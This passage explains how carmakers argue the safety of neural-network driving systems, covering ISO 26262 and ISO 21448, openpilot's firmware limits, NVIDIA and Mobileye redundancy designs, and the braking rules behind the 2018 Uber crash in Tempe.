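Carmakers organise much of this evidence around two international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor, corrupted memory or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily a driver could regain control. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Sudden unintended steering at motorway speed usually gets a D. Functions that need only ordinary quality control get the label QM.

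The standard lets engineers split a requirement between two parts of the system if the parts are sufficiently independent and each can meet the requirement alone. A level D requirement can become B plus B, C plus A, or D plus QM. In the last arrangement, a learned planner could carry only QM, while a simple checker and the brakes it controls carry the full D. The company then has to apply the most demanding development methods to a few thousand lines of code instead of a neural network.

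The two conditions limit how often this works. A checker can clip acceleration at 2 m/s² by itself because it needs only the command, but to prevent collisions it also needs the other cars' positions. If those come from the planner's own network, as they mostly did for the guard on TFv6, one missed vehicle makes both the planner and the checker fail, and the split is not valid for that requirement. A shared processor or power supply can also undermine their independence.

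ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed. A camera with no defect may fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, and a correct IDM may then accelerate towards the lorry. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such failures, then change the design or restrict where the car may drive. They also test for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. Regulation No. 157 likewise separates functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as those caused by missed detections.

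Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 provides a way to certify a neural network on its own. ISO 26262 calls for engineers to trace each software requirement to the code that fulfils it, but no particular group of weights fulfils a requirement such as "stop for pedestrians". ISO 21448 covers performance, but the evidence applies only to one function with particular sensors on particular roads, so the same network in a car with a lower camera would need new evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on training data and safety arguments for AI in vehicles, but the company must still justify the complete function.

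### openpilot

Openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the US company comma.ai, is the clearest public example of a learned driver working within fixed limits. It runs on a small device behind the windscreen, and anyone can read its driving code. A neural network turns camera images into a planned path, and ordinary code converts the path's curvature into steering commands. On many cars, that code is a PID controller that compares desired and actual sideways acceleration and adds a feedforward term.

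Every command then passes through firmware on a separate microcontroller. The firmware blocks messages that exceed the limits for that car model, and it stops accepting commands when the driver brakes. comma.ai's safety document bases the limits on ISO standards for lane keeping and cruise control. They typically allow acceleration up to 2 m/s² and braking up to 3.5 m/s². A car at 30 m/s needs 129 metres to stop at that rate, and any harder braking must come from the driver or the car's factory emergency system, if that is still active.

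The firmware has no camera or map, so it cannot detect whether a permitted command steers towards a lorry. comma.ai estimates in its document that steering at the limit moves the car 1 metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would cross the line sooner. The safety argument therefore depends on an attentive driver, and the limits are meant to give that driver time to react. The network's weights are public, but most of its training data is not.

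### NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA with two complete stacks. An end-to-end model does most of the driving, and a classical stack runs in parallel for redundancy and what NVIDIA calls guardrails. It is a driver-assistance system, so the driver remains responsible.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a component that evaluates whether the learned model can handle the situation with confidence and, if not, has the classical stack drive. This resembles the Simplex design from the section on overriding requests. The classical stack has more power here than openpilot's firmware does, because it can replace the whole plan.

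If the component relies on the learned model's own confidence to make that judgement, it will miss mistakes made with high confidence. Comparing the plan with independently detected objects can catch some of them. NVIDIA's announcement did not give the switching criteria, how often the classical stack takes over, or the control laws beneath the two stacks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the handover happens early enough for the classical stack to recover.

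### Mobileye

Mobileye, whose engineers devised RSS, uses those distances to limit what its planner may do. In 2024 it also described a way to combine three subsystems when a majority vote is impossible, as with the exact position of a lane. The primary system gives an answer, and a second, the guardian, checks whether it is acceptable. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the answer from the third, the fallback.

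The combination fails only if at least two of its three parts fail together. If the primary is wrong, a working guardian rejects its answer and a working fallback replaces it. If the guardian wrongly rejects a good answer, a working fallback still gives a correct one. Suppose each part fails in 1 of 10,000 situations. If the failures are independent, the combination fails in at most about 3 of 100 million. But if 1% of each part's failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as heavy spray, that cause alone makes the combination fail in 1 of a million situations, more than 30 times as often.

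The guardian can reject the primary's output, and the RSS rules can reject a manoeuvre that leaves too little distance. Mobileye's description explains the logic, but to check the result, an outside engineer would also need the measured failure rates, the overlap between failures, and the RSS values used in production cars.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a rule for suppressing emergency braking had contributed to the crash.

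The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. Steady braking at 1.8 m/s² would have stopped it in time. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had worried about false alarms, so the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits of 7 m/s² of deceleration and 5 m/s³ of jerk. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, leaving the operator to intervene. The operator had been looking at a phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (17.4 m/s).

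By the time the software recognised the danger, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 19.3 m/s, too close to stop. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s. With the jerk limit in place, the braking would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit her at 15.6 m/s. Even without the one-second delay, a limit meant for comfort and for avoiding false alarms would have removed most of the benefit of braking.

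Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking while its own system drove, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the factory system on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber afterwards removed the one-second suppression and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, braking from the moment of recognition would have reduced the impact speed to 10.6 m/s. Uber's original rule, which prohibited hard braking when it could only make a collision less severe, would conflict with Regulation No. 157. Under that regulation, an emergency manoeuvre must be intended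 to avoid or mitigate a collision and must use full braking if necessary.
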